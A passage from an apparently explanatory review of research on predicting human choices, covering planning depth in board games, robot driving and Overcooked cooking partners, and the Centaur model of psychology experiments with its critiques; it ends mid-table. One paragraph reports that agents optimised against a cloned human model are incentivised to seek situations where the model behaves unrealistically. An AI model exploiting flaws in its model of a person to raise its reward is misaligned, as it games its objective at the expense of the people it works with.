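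This advantage has limits. A network can also predict thinking times if it learns from recorded times, as Allie did in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues explained the effects of practice by refitting their model after each session, but they did not forecast how much anyone would improve.

### First-time players

Planning may be less useful for predicting beginners' choices. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played 40 unfamiliar board games and tic-tac-toe, each game only once. The games differed in board size and rules for winning.

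Two predictors were compared over 9,892 moves. One looks a single step ahead and values a move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. The other, adapted from the four-in-a-row model, searches about five moves deep. The one-step predictor typically gave people's moves a probability 1.7 times as high as the deep one did. The deep one was only 1.2 times better than random guessing, though it evaluated about 500 times as many positions as the one-step predictor. It also valued positions differently, so depth may not explain the whole difference. Later in the games, deeper versions of the one-step predictor did about as well as the original, perhaps because fewer empty squares make it easier to think ahead.

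These results fit the finding that planning depth grows with practice, but they are hard to reconcile with the laboratory estimate of 4 to 6, since people there had not played for long either. Half an hour of repeated play may be enough for people to start looking ahead, or the laboratory estimates may be too high. Planning depth also depends on the problem. In a puzzle task in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, the planner that best matched people's first attempts looked only as far ahead as each puzzle required, which ranged from one step to eight.

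Models that include search do not always predict choices better than models without it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row and extracted a tree of the moves and replies that each model considered in its written reasoning. For all 13 language models, a predictor that valued only the first move was more accurate than one that used the whole tree. Deleting the deeper analysis from the reasoning of three of the models barely changed their moves. The models' choices hardly depended on the look-ahead in their reasoning. The comparison with people is indirect, because Chen and colleagues read the trees from text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred them from moves.

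## Predicting a partner in driving and cooking simulations

Unlike an economist's forecast of when someone will retire, a robot car's forecast of another driver affects that driver, because the car uses it to choose a manoeuvre and the driver then reacts. The predictor therefore has to forecast reactions to actions that may not appear in its training data. Researchers have studied this problem in simulated driving and in a cooking game. The machine chooses its own actions by planning or by trial and error, and researchers ask how much planning it should assume the person does.

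### Overtaking a simulated driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019) put a robot car behind another car on a simulated road. The robot earned reward for moving forward without colliding or leaving its lane. It could earn the most by edging slightly out of its lane so that the other driver made room, which required predicting accurately how the driver would react.

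They compared two main kinds of predictor. The goal-based predictor assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of five quantities, such as forward progress and distance from other cars. It learns only the weights, using inverse reinforcement learning to search for the values that best explain recorded driving. To forecast, it computes the driver's best plan for the next five steps, given what the robot intends to do. The other predictor is a neural network that learns the driver's responses directly and assumes nothing about goals.

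The "driver" was also a program, which let the researchers control how far it departed from the goal-based predictor's assumptions. When the driver matched those assumptions exactly, the robot earned the highest reward with the goal-based predictor. The network came close, but needed about a hundred times as much data.

The network also needed a different kind of data. When it learned from the same recordings as the goal-based predictor, the robot never passed the other car. The recordings showed the driver reacting to other manoeuvres, and they did not cover the situations that the robot's new plans led to. Errors can also build up over a sequence of forecasts. If a network has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and one mistake leads to a situation where all its later forecasts are wrong, it makes about two wrong forecasts on average over 20 steps, compared with 0.2 if each mistake had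 no further effect.

The network only did well after the researchers repeatedly let the robot drive using it, recorded the other driver's responses and retrained it. Doing this with real people would mean putting them on the road with a robot that still predicts them badly.

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in seven ways.

| Change to the driver | Better predictor for the robot |
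|---|---|
| Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Goal-based |
| Moves away as soon as the robot angles towards its lane | Goal-based |
| Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Goal-based |
| Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply | Goal-based |
| Is more sensitive to distance in some directions than in others | Network, after about 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network, after about 500 samples |
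| Drives slowly and stops when a car comes close behind | Network, by a wide margin |

The first two rows are weak evidence that the goal-based predictor tolerates wrong assumptions. The robot was almost never in the driver's blind spot, and both cars started in the same lane, so these changes hardly affected the driver's behaviour.

The short-sighted driver is more informative because it had exactly the goals the predictor assumed. The predictor failed because it planned further ahead than the driver. The predictor settled on its final behaviour after about 250 samples, and more data did not help. With the network, the robot eventually learned that it could push this driver aside without a full lane change.

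The researchers also trained both predictors on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones without retraining. The goal-based predictor did better every time, even with the driver who stopped in a panic. A wrong assumption about goals can therefore be more useful than a network trained on someone else's behaviour. All these scores measure the robot's reward, not the accuracy of its forecasts, and come from one driving task with no real drivers.

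### Cooking with a cloned partner

Wrongly predicting what the other player will do has different effects in competition and cooperation. A chess program that expects a perfect reply gains if its opponent blunders, but if two people are carrying a table together and one wrongly expects the other to turn left, both are worse off.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The five kitchen layouts create different problems, such as a narrow space where the cooks collide or a counter that separates one cook from the pots.

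Some agents trained by playing with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar agents. They learned to play very well together, but developed habits that people do not share. In one kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top pot. A person might start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for soup from the top.

To train an agent to play with people, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing 12 to 17 games of about three minutes on each layout. They trained a small network to copy the players' actions, a method called behaviour cloning. This clone predicts what people will do without any planning. A second agent learned by trial and error to earn as many points as possible with the clone as its partner.

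The researchers then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over both the agent trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained in a population (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, it also scored higher with a person than two people did together.

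These results exclude 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When the researchers included those games, the lead over the agent trained with copies of itself fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). People may also test a machine in real use, so the weaker result is relevant.

Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's own behaviour to predict what people would do. The clones predicted people's actions much better than the agents trained only with each other. Those agents' predictions were often confident and wrong, as were those of Nash equilibrium in the matrix games.

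The clone had several limitations:

- It sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into the other cook, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same position.
- In two of the five kitchens it played much worse than people, and these were the kitchens where training with it brought no clear advantage.
- It didn't learn during a game. Real players worked out an agent's habits and moved out of its way, which probably helped the agents with odd habits more than it helped the agent trained with the clone.

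Using a clone to search for the best actions can make the clone's errors worse. In a separate experiment, Carroll and colleagues had a planner work out its best actions against one clone, then paired the planner with a second clone trained on other games. The two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) explain in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that an agent rewarded for doing well with a model of a person has an incentive to find situations where the model behaves unrealistically. These situations are rare in recorded human play, so there is little data to correct the model's behaviour in them.

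### Noisy optimisation with a memory

The goal-based driving predictor needs little data but cannot represent a person with unusual habits. A clone can, but it needs recordings from the same kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tried to combine the advantages of both in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*.

They started from the usual model of noisy optimisation, called Boltzmann rationality. It applies the softmax rule to whole courses of action:

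P(course of action) ∝ e^(β × total reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. If someone walks to work by the longer route A four days in a row, the model still predicts the shorter route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first. People tend to repeat their choices, so their past mistakes help predict their future ones.

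Laidlaw and Dragan instead assigned probabilities to policies. A policy is a rule that gives the chance of each action in every situation:

P(policy) ∝ e^(β × expected total reward)

This model also starts from the assumption that people do roughly what serves them best. After each observed action, it raises the probability of the policies that would have produced that action.

This simplified example uses invented numbers and only two policies. One takes route B 90% of the time and has a starting probability of 0.9. The other takes route A 90% of the time and has a starting probability of 0.1. The first forecast for route A is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The two terms are equal, so if the person takes route A on the first day, both policies become equally probable and the forecast for the next day is 50%. The table compares this with a noisy-optimisation model that gives the same first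 forecast.

| Days on which the person took route A | Forecast of A, noisy optimisation | Forecast of A, distribution over policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 4 | 18% | 90% |

Overcooked has far too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state of the game and a list of 1,000 random numbers, where each list produces a different simulated player. The training rewarded high scores and variety among the players. They then simulated a game for each of 50,000 players and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from that player's earlier actions. Neither network learned from human games. The second network forecasts without searching because the optimisation happened beforehand, as with the chess networks that learned from an engine's evaluations.

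They tested it on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of real players in three kitchens. Noisy optimisation predicted no better than random guessing, even though the model had the correct goal. The distribution over policies used only data from the current game so far, and each game lasted about three minutes, but it did almost as well as a clone trained on other people's games.

Players did nothing in most time steps, so a model can score well by predicting that they will do nothing. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this with a version of the full model that updated on behaviour in the same way but started from random policies with no goal. It seemed to match the clone, but it predicted poorly once they removed the time steps in which players did nothing. This is good evidence that knowing the goal helped. With those steps removed, noisy optimisation improved but was still less accurate than the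 full model, which was slightly less accurate than the clone.

The evidence that the model makes a better partner is weaker, because the researchers tested this only with a simulated human trained by behaviour cloning. Agents trained with the distribution over policies did better than agents trained with noisy optimisation. But giving them access to their partner's earlier actions made little difference to cooperation, even though updating on those actions had improved the forecasts. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with this access may be harder to train.

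### What an assumed goal saves

Ho and Griffiths describe a trade-off between accuracy and generalisability in models of human decisions. A model that assumes a person's goal rules out most possible patterns of behaviour, so it needs little data to choose among the rest. If the person's real behaviour is among those it ruled out, more data cannot correct its forecast.

A driver wants to avoid a collision whatever the robot does, so the goal also carries over to new manoeuvres, as preferences carry over to new pension rules in the Lucas critique.

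Occasional random mistakes do little harm to a goal-based predictor, since softmax allows for them. Consistent departures from its predictions do more harm, and they can come from how people pursue a goal as well as from the goal itself. The short-sighted driver had the goal the predictor assumed, and Overcooked players presumably wanted to deliver soup, but in both cases the predictor assumed better planning than the person was doing. Estimating how far ahead the person plans, as van Opheusden and colleagues did for four-in-a-row, instead of fixing it in advance, would partly remedy this.

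Yang and colleagues used the goal only as a starting point. They trained an agent to play well with a copy of itself across many kitchens, then continued training the same network on human games. This resembles Bourgin and colleagues' pre-training on BEAST, except that the network starts from near-optimal play instead of a theory of how people choose. Because the network could already play well, it could use the limited human data to learn how people fall short. It needed much less human data than a clone trained from random weights, and it generalized better to new kitchens.

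Agents trained with ordinary clones did worse in these tests than agents trained with copies of themselves, the reverse of the 2019 result. The task was harder because one clone had to cover many kitchens. Yang and colleagues tested their agents only with simulated people.

### Programs instead of goals

Everyday behaviour may follow routines that a predictor can copy without working out why people follow them. To predict a pedestrian at a crossing, it is often enough to know that people wait for the green light and then walk. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a predictor called ROTE on this idea. It works as follows:

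1. A language model reads a record of someone's actions and writes many short Python programs that could have produced them.
2. ROTE gives each program a weight according to how well it reproduces the actions, with some allowance for mistakes. If the allowance is 10% and there are six possible actions, a program that gets one action wrong loses a factor of 0.9/0.02 = 45 compared with one that gets it right.
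3. ROTE runs the most probable programs in the current situation and combines their forecasts.

The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world, where agents move coloured blocks, and in a simulator of household tasks. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the other methods, which included behaviour cloning and a system that infers beliefs and goals. In a separate study, people played in the grid world while other people tried to predict what they would do. ROTE predicted the players' actions about as accurately as the human observers did.

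This is the strongest recent result for predicting people in such simulations without assuming a goal. However, the people in the study acted alone, so the result doesn't show how well ROTE predicts someone reacting to a partner. Most of the other test data came from artificial agents. The researchers wrote the grid-world agents as short programs, which gave ROTE an advantage similar to the one the goal-based predictor had with a driver that matched its assumptions.

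Goal-based methods have also improved. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft by inferring the design from the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant outperformed one trained by imitation, and in a study with real players it reduced the number of actions they needed. Imitation is probably less useful here because recordings of builders can cover only a tiny share of the possible houses.

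### Partners trained without human data

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their clone might have helped simply by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not it behaved like a person. They suggested testing this by training a single agent on many kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents across many computer-generated kitchens and kept copies from early, middle and late in training, so that some were less skilled. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of these copies, also in many kitchens.

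In the main test, 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), training with a variety of deliberately imperfect partners also helped agents cooperate with 40 human players.

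Variety can therefore replace recordings of people to some extent, but none of the five rivals in Zhang and colleagues' study had trained with a cloned human. The study doesn't show whether adding human data would have improved the agent further.

The agent still learned to predict its partner. During training, its network had to forecast the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the other cook does. Agents trained without this task cooperated less well with unfamiliar artificial partners. The agent in *CooT* (2025) also learns about its partner, adjusting to the play it has observed. Of 36 people who tried it and other agents in one Overcooked kitchen, 18 chose it as their favourite partner.

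## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

Most of the predictors described so far forecast only one kind of choice. A network trained on matrix games, for example, cannot take a chess position as input. Marcel Binz and 39 colleagues, including Peterson and Griffiths from the choices13k work, built Centaur, a single model to forecast choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in text. They introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

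Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model with about 70 billion weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta had already trained Llama on a huge amount of ordinary text, so Centaur started with general knowledge about people, games and money.

### How an experiment becomes text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments cover gambles, slot machines, memory tests, learning to sort objects into categories, and tasks that take several steps. Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment by hand as text. Each text follows one person through a whole session, up to a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

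One example is the 4-or-3 problem. In the text, the participant picks a lottery by pressing N or U, and a random draw from that lottery goes towards their bonus. The text lists the payoffs and probabilities, followed by the participant's choice of the sure 3, with the letter U inside double angle brackets. In experiments with feedback, the text also includes the outcome before the next trial.

The brackets mark the answers the model has to predict. During training, only errors on those answers counted, so Centaur learned to predict people's choices and not the wording of the instructions.

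The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged, storing them in a rounded form to save memory, and trained small additions called adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W. With an adapter, the layer computes

output = XW + α × X L₁ L₂

Here L₁ has 8 columns, L₂ has 8 rows, and α scales the adapter's contribution. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000. Over the whole network, the adapters add about 100 million weights, an increase of 0.15%. Training used a single pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting. It took about five days on one data-centre graphics processor.

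### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with untuned Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, such as prospect theory and several reinforcement learning models. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per response.

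| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models and 0.56 for Llama. It beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. Tuning Llama for other purposes, such as following instructions, did not improve its predictions of people's choices, so the gain came from the behavioural data.

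The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets and kept the structure of the task. In the third row, the specialised model took its parameters from an experiment with two slot machines and did little better than guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. Psych-101 included experiments with more than three machines, though none with exactly three, so this change was not very large for Centaur. For logical reasoning, the researchers found no specialised model they could transfer from the training data.

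Six further experiments covered topics such as moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur clearly beat untuned Llama in five of them. In the sixth, which required a long series of dependent decisions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.14). That test had only a few thousand choices, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the experiment that depended most on thinking ahead gave the weakest evidence that tuning helped.

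### What a person's earlier choices give away

By the fiftieth trial, Centaur's input contains the person's 49 earlier choices, so it can pick up that this person likes risk or tends to press the same key twice. The specialised models also use earlier outcomes in learning tasks, but each had one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each person.

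A calculation with the 2015 competition data shows how much a person's past choices can improve predictions. In the 4-or-3 problem before feedback, a predictor given the exact share of gambles but no information about the person would score 0.68 per choice. A rule that ignores the payoffs and assigns a probability of 0.87 to the person's previous choice, the rate at which students repeated their choices, would do better, scoring about 0.39.

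On choices13k and on an experiment about waiting for larger rewards, Centaur scored better than the estimated noise ceiling because its input also included the person's other choices, which the ceiling leaves out. To check how much this helped, Binz and colleagues presented each choice on its own. Centaur then did about as well as the specialised models, which reached roughly half of the ceiling. So for these two experiments, its advantage came from the person's history and not from a better understanding of the problem.

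A forecaster can legitimately use this history to predict the next choice of a person they have been watching, but it is not available for predicting how new people will respond to a new problem, which was the task in the choice prediction competitions.

### The two-step task

The experiment with spaceships and magic carpets is called the two-step task. Psychologists designed it to separate planning from habit. In each round, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Spaceship F goes to planet M 70% of the time and to planet S otherwise, and spaceship V does the reverse. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

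Suppose someone takes V, lands on M by the unusual route and finds treasure. A chooser who works by habit repeats whatever paid off and takes V again. Psychologists call this **model-free** learning. A **model-based** chooser works out which spaceship is more likely to return to M. If the best alien on M now pays off 60% of the time and the best one on S 40%, the values are

- F: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54
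- V: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

and this chooser switches to F. The calculation is a short case of planning.

| What happened last time | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same spaceship | Same spaceship |
| Usual planet, no treasure | Other spaceship | Other spaceship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same spaceship | Other spaceship |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Other spaceship | Same spaceship |

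The table shows what each kind of chooser tends to do next. People show a mixture of the two patterns. The specialised model in the magic-carpet test combined both kinds of learning, but Centaur's forecasts were still clearly better (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69).

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on the task with its own earlier choices as its history. Some runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as people's runs did. Centaur had therefore learned to produce the range of behaviour in the population, not only the average.

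These runs don't show that Centaur plans. A program could reproduce the right-hand column by looking up the last round in the table, without using any probabilities. A good forecast needs more than the last round because the aliens' chances drift, but a network could learn the longer patterns in the same way. Centaur had plenty of opportunity to learn them, since Psych-101 includes the spaceship version of the task.

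In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur's good fit is weak evidence about how it works. They gave five recent language models a description of the task and an example of its reward pattern, without tuning them on human choices. The models' scores for predicting 300 human decisions were close to Centaur's reported score, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

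This is a weak comparison. Da Pelo and colleagues could not always read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting that should give the same answer every time, so the counts reflect leftover randomness in the system more than the models' uncertainty. They say that their scores and Centaur's are not strictly comparable.

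### Running Centaur on its own choices

In normal testing, a model predicts each choice from the person's actual earlier choices. If Centaur wrongly predicts that someone will press N, the next input still records that they pressed U. In an **open-loop simulation**, researchers run the model on its own earlier choices, so nothing corrects its mistakes. Binz and colleagues call this a much stronger test.

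Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting choices and simulating them with a person who chooses between two slot machines. Machine 1 pays off 80% of the time and machine 2 only 20%, and after 50 rounds the chances swap without warning. A typical person chooses machine 1 until a few rounds after the swap, then moves to machine 2. If they switch only once in 100 rounds, the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly. In a simulation, the same rule behaves very differently from a person, because it picks a machine at random and stays with it almost regardless of what it pays.

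They tested whether Centaur had this weakness in three tasks.

- **The swapping slot machines.** Centaur forecast the choices better than untuned Llama did. In open-loop runs, however, it adjusted only weakly to the swap, and some runs never switched at all. Untuned Llama's runs looked more like normal learning.
- **A task about exploring.** People choose between two slot machines with either one or six free choices to come. With six, they explore more at first, because they can use what they learn. Centaur's forecasts of people were about as good as the specialised model's, but its own runs did not show this difference.
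- **A card-sorting test outside Psych-101.** People have to work out a hidden sorting rule, which changes without notice. The specialised model beat Centaur both at forecasting and in simulation. Centaur made many more errors than people, either keeping to the old rule or abandoning the right one.

In the first result, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simulated learner, not with people. They generated the choices from a simple reinforcement model, which does adapt after a swap, as people do.

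The second result conflicts with the *Nature* paper, where Binz and colleagues ran the same exploration task and found that Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, people earned 52.8, and both sought information to a similar degree. The match in points is loose, because their test counted any gap below 3 points as equivalent, and 3 points is as large as the typical difference between two runs. A model and a person can also earn the same total while exploring differently. The disagreement about exploration is harder to explain, and neither paper resolves it.

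A likely cause of the stuck runs is that Centaur uses the history to infer what sort of person it is predicting. If it happens to repeat a choice several times, the history looks like that of a person who repeats choices, so it predicts more repetition. The cloned cooks in Overcooked had a similar problem when they repeatedly walked into the other player.

The failures matter for Centaur's proposed use in trying out experiments before running them on people, because the model would then have no earlier human choices to rely on. They matter less for predicting the next choice in a session already under way.

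### Does Centaur use the task or the pattern of answers?

A person's successive answers have patterns of their own, such as runs of the same key. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argued that Centaur relies on these patterns. On four experiments, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed information about the task from the text.

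Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one of them, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens after learning how leafy and how branched each tree is. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

1. They removed the instructions but kept the description of every trial.
2. They removed everything except the keys the person had pressed.
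3. They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when given only the pressed keys, and on all four when given no instructions or the misleading order. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and depends on superficial cues. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using at least some of what they removed.

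The misleading instruction is a doubtful test of understanding, because the rest of the text still recorded a person who sometimes pressed J and sometimes another key. Anyone predicting that person's choices would conclude that the person was not following the instruction and would disregard it.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the analysis on more experiments. They used eight smaller models that they had tuned on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur. For each altered text, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing was left:

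retention = (guessing score − score with altered text) / (guessing score − score with original text)

With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the original text and 0.48 without the instructions, its retention is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or 84%. The average retention reported for removing instructions was also 84%.

| What the text still contains | Average retention over 27 experiments |
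|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Layout of each trial and the choices, with vague words in place of details | −12% |
| Only the earlier choices | −26% |

In the third row, for example, "some points" replaces the number of points won. Without the details, the models did worse than guessing. So in these experiments they relied mostly on what participants saw and the outcomes they got. Oh and Gobet confirm that removing instructions makes predictions only slightly worse, and that earlier choices are enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined. The claim does not hold for the models in general.

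A score below guessing means that the models made confident wrong forecasts, which could happen partly because the altered text looked unlike anything in training. The test therefore shows that these models use the details, but not how well a predictor trained only on earlier choices would do.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the forecasts in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects and order is irrelevant. It changed them a lot in a task where each offer depends on the person's last answer. Both results are consistent with a model that uses the structure of the task.

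### Prediction without cognition

Other critics accept Centaur's scores but question what they mean. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory rules out some behaviour, such as recalling long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur rules out none, because the same training would fit almost any data with a regular pattern. It also does not explain the steps that lead to a choice.

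They note that Centaur has 7,000 times as many weights as there are choices in its training data. They also say that, measured in bits, the model is 14 million times larger than the data, but their own figures of 16 bits per weight and 5 bits per choice give about 22,000. A network that large could memorise every answer, but memorising can't explain the scores on new people, and training adjusted only the adapters, which have about ten weights per choice.

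A more practical objection is that nobody has given the text versions of the experiments to people. In a go/no-go task, participants respond quickly to some signals and hold back for others. The task is difficult because of the time pressure, which a written description lacks. Centaur's predictions may still match what people did in the laboratory, but they are based on a different version of the task.

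Jeffery Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could show. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, writes that Centaur recalled too many digits and responded at superhuman speed. Centaur's good score for recalling digits came from lists of a certain length, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, and the critics complain that this performance doesn't carry over to cases outside the training data.

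The reaction-time result doesn't directly contradict the *Nature* paper, because Binz and colleagues never had Centaur predict response times itself. They relied on the long-standing finding that people respond more slowly when they are less certain. A regression using the spread of Centaur's forecasts accounted for 87% of the variation in almost 4 million response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. These percentages include variation that the regression assigned to differences between groups in the data, so the forecasts alone explain less.

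For someone who only wants to predict choices, the lack of a theory matters mainly when the situation changes, as in the digit result. A theory with a memory limit would predict failure on any list longer than that limit, but a network that has learned from short lists may copy a long one.

### Much smaller models

Oh and Gobet tested whether predicting people's choices takes a network as large as Centaur. They tuned 14 language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. They averaged scores over 38 tasks, so their numbers are not comparable with Centaur's 0.44. On their measure, a rerun of the 70-billion-weight Centaur scored 0.524.

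A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.731 before tuning and 0.528 after it. A 14-billion-weight model from the same family scored 0.647 before and 0.509 after. Tuning therefore mattered about ten times as much as size. With larger adapters, even the 0.6-billion-weight model matched or beat the rerun of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. The comparison slightly favours the small models, because Centaur's base weights were stored at lower precision.

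More data of the same kind would add little. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of people in the training data, the largest model's gain shrank with each further doubling, from 0.016 for the first to 0.008 for the last.

The result was different for 18 experiments that Psych-101 does not include. The eight tuned models in the main comparison scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Only three of the 14 tuned models beat an *untuned* model with 14 billion weights, which scored 0.869. So small models can replace Centaur for predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments, but predictions for an unfamiliar experiment depend much more on the general knowledge in a large network. Binz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their smaller version of Centaur, which has 8 billion weights.

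Training the small models took 3 to 49 hours on one graphics processor, compared with five days for Centaur. Oh and Gobet suggest using the small models to estimate the noise ceiling, but consider the estimates reliable only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Kuperwajs and colleagues similarly used a network to find what their planning model of four-in-a-row had missed.

### From Centaur to a rule with two parameters

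Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way themselves. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, listed from most to least reliable, had rated them positively. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to generate a possible explanation of the choices. In that explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

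This rule fitted better than the three strategies that the original study had considered, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then inspected the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. So they blended the two parts of the rule:

score = σ × (r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/4 + r₄/8) + (1 − σ) × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

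Each r is 1 for a positive rating and 0 otherwise, and σ measures how strongly a person favours the reliable experts. Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. A scores 1.125 and B 0.875 in the first bracket, while A scores 2 and B 3 in the second. Someone with σ above 0.8 chooses A, and anyone else chooses B. The rule's second parameter sets the amount of noise in a softmax choice between the two products' overall scores.

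The blended rule matched Centaur, scoring 71.7 against 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The researchers fitted the rule's two parameters to the same people's choices, so this isn't a test on held-out data, and the experiment had fewer than 100 participants. Still, the large network helped find a predictor that almost anyone could calculate by hand, and it was no longer needed once the rule was found.

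### Is Centaur cheap, and is it free of planning?

Tuning Centaur took one processor five days, but only because Meta had already trained the base model, Llama, on vast amounts of text. The tuning also depended on 160 experiments that other researchers had paid for and that the Centaur team transcribed by hand. The method can still save psychologists work, since Orr and colleagues acknowledge that it removes the need to design a model for each task.

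Centaur needs far more computation than a planner does for simple tasks. A network does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it processes. The median session in Psych-101 has 4,183 tokens, so processing it once takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. The planning calculation in the two-step task takes four multiplications per round. In chess, a planner can need more computation than Centaur, because its search may have to examine millions of positions.

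Whether Centaur plans is harder to answer. It has no search procedure and makes each forecast in a single pass through the network. Da Pelo and colleagues score it zero for planning in the two-step task because it has no explicit table of the chances of reaching each planet. But that score reflects how engineers built the network, not what it learned to compute. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's chess network uses information about future moves, though it has no explicit table of them either.

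Centaur also had more ways to learn to plan than the chess networks did. Llama's training text contains many accounts of people thinking ahead, and people who planned made some of the choices in Psych-101. Tuning may have taught Centaur to reproduce these people's choices without planning, or to plan only when the person in the text seems to be planning.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with experiments. In the two-step task, they could change the text only so that spaceship F now usually goes to planet S, and see whether Centaur's forecasts change as a planner's would. They could also look for each planet's value in the network's internal numbers and check whether replacing it changes which spaceship Centaur predicts the person will choose. Binz and colleagues list studying Centaur's internal workings as future work.

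## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the eight cases. The rows use different measures of accuracy, so each score can be compared only with the other score in its row.

| Case | How far ahead the choice requires looking | Best cheap predictor | Best planning predictor | Which did better, and on what test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 2018 competition | Not at all | Gradient boosting on top of BEAST (ENO 23.7) | None entered | No comparison; the test used new gambles from the same generator |
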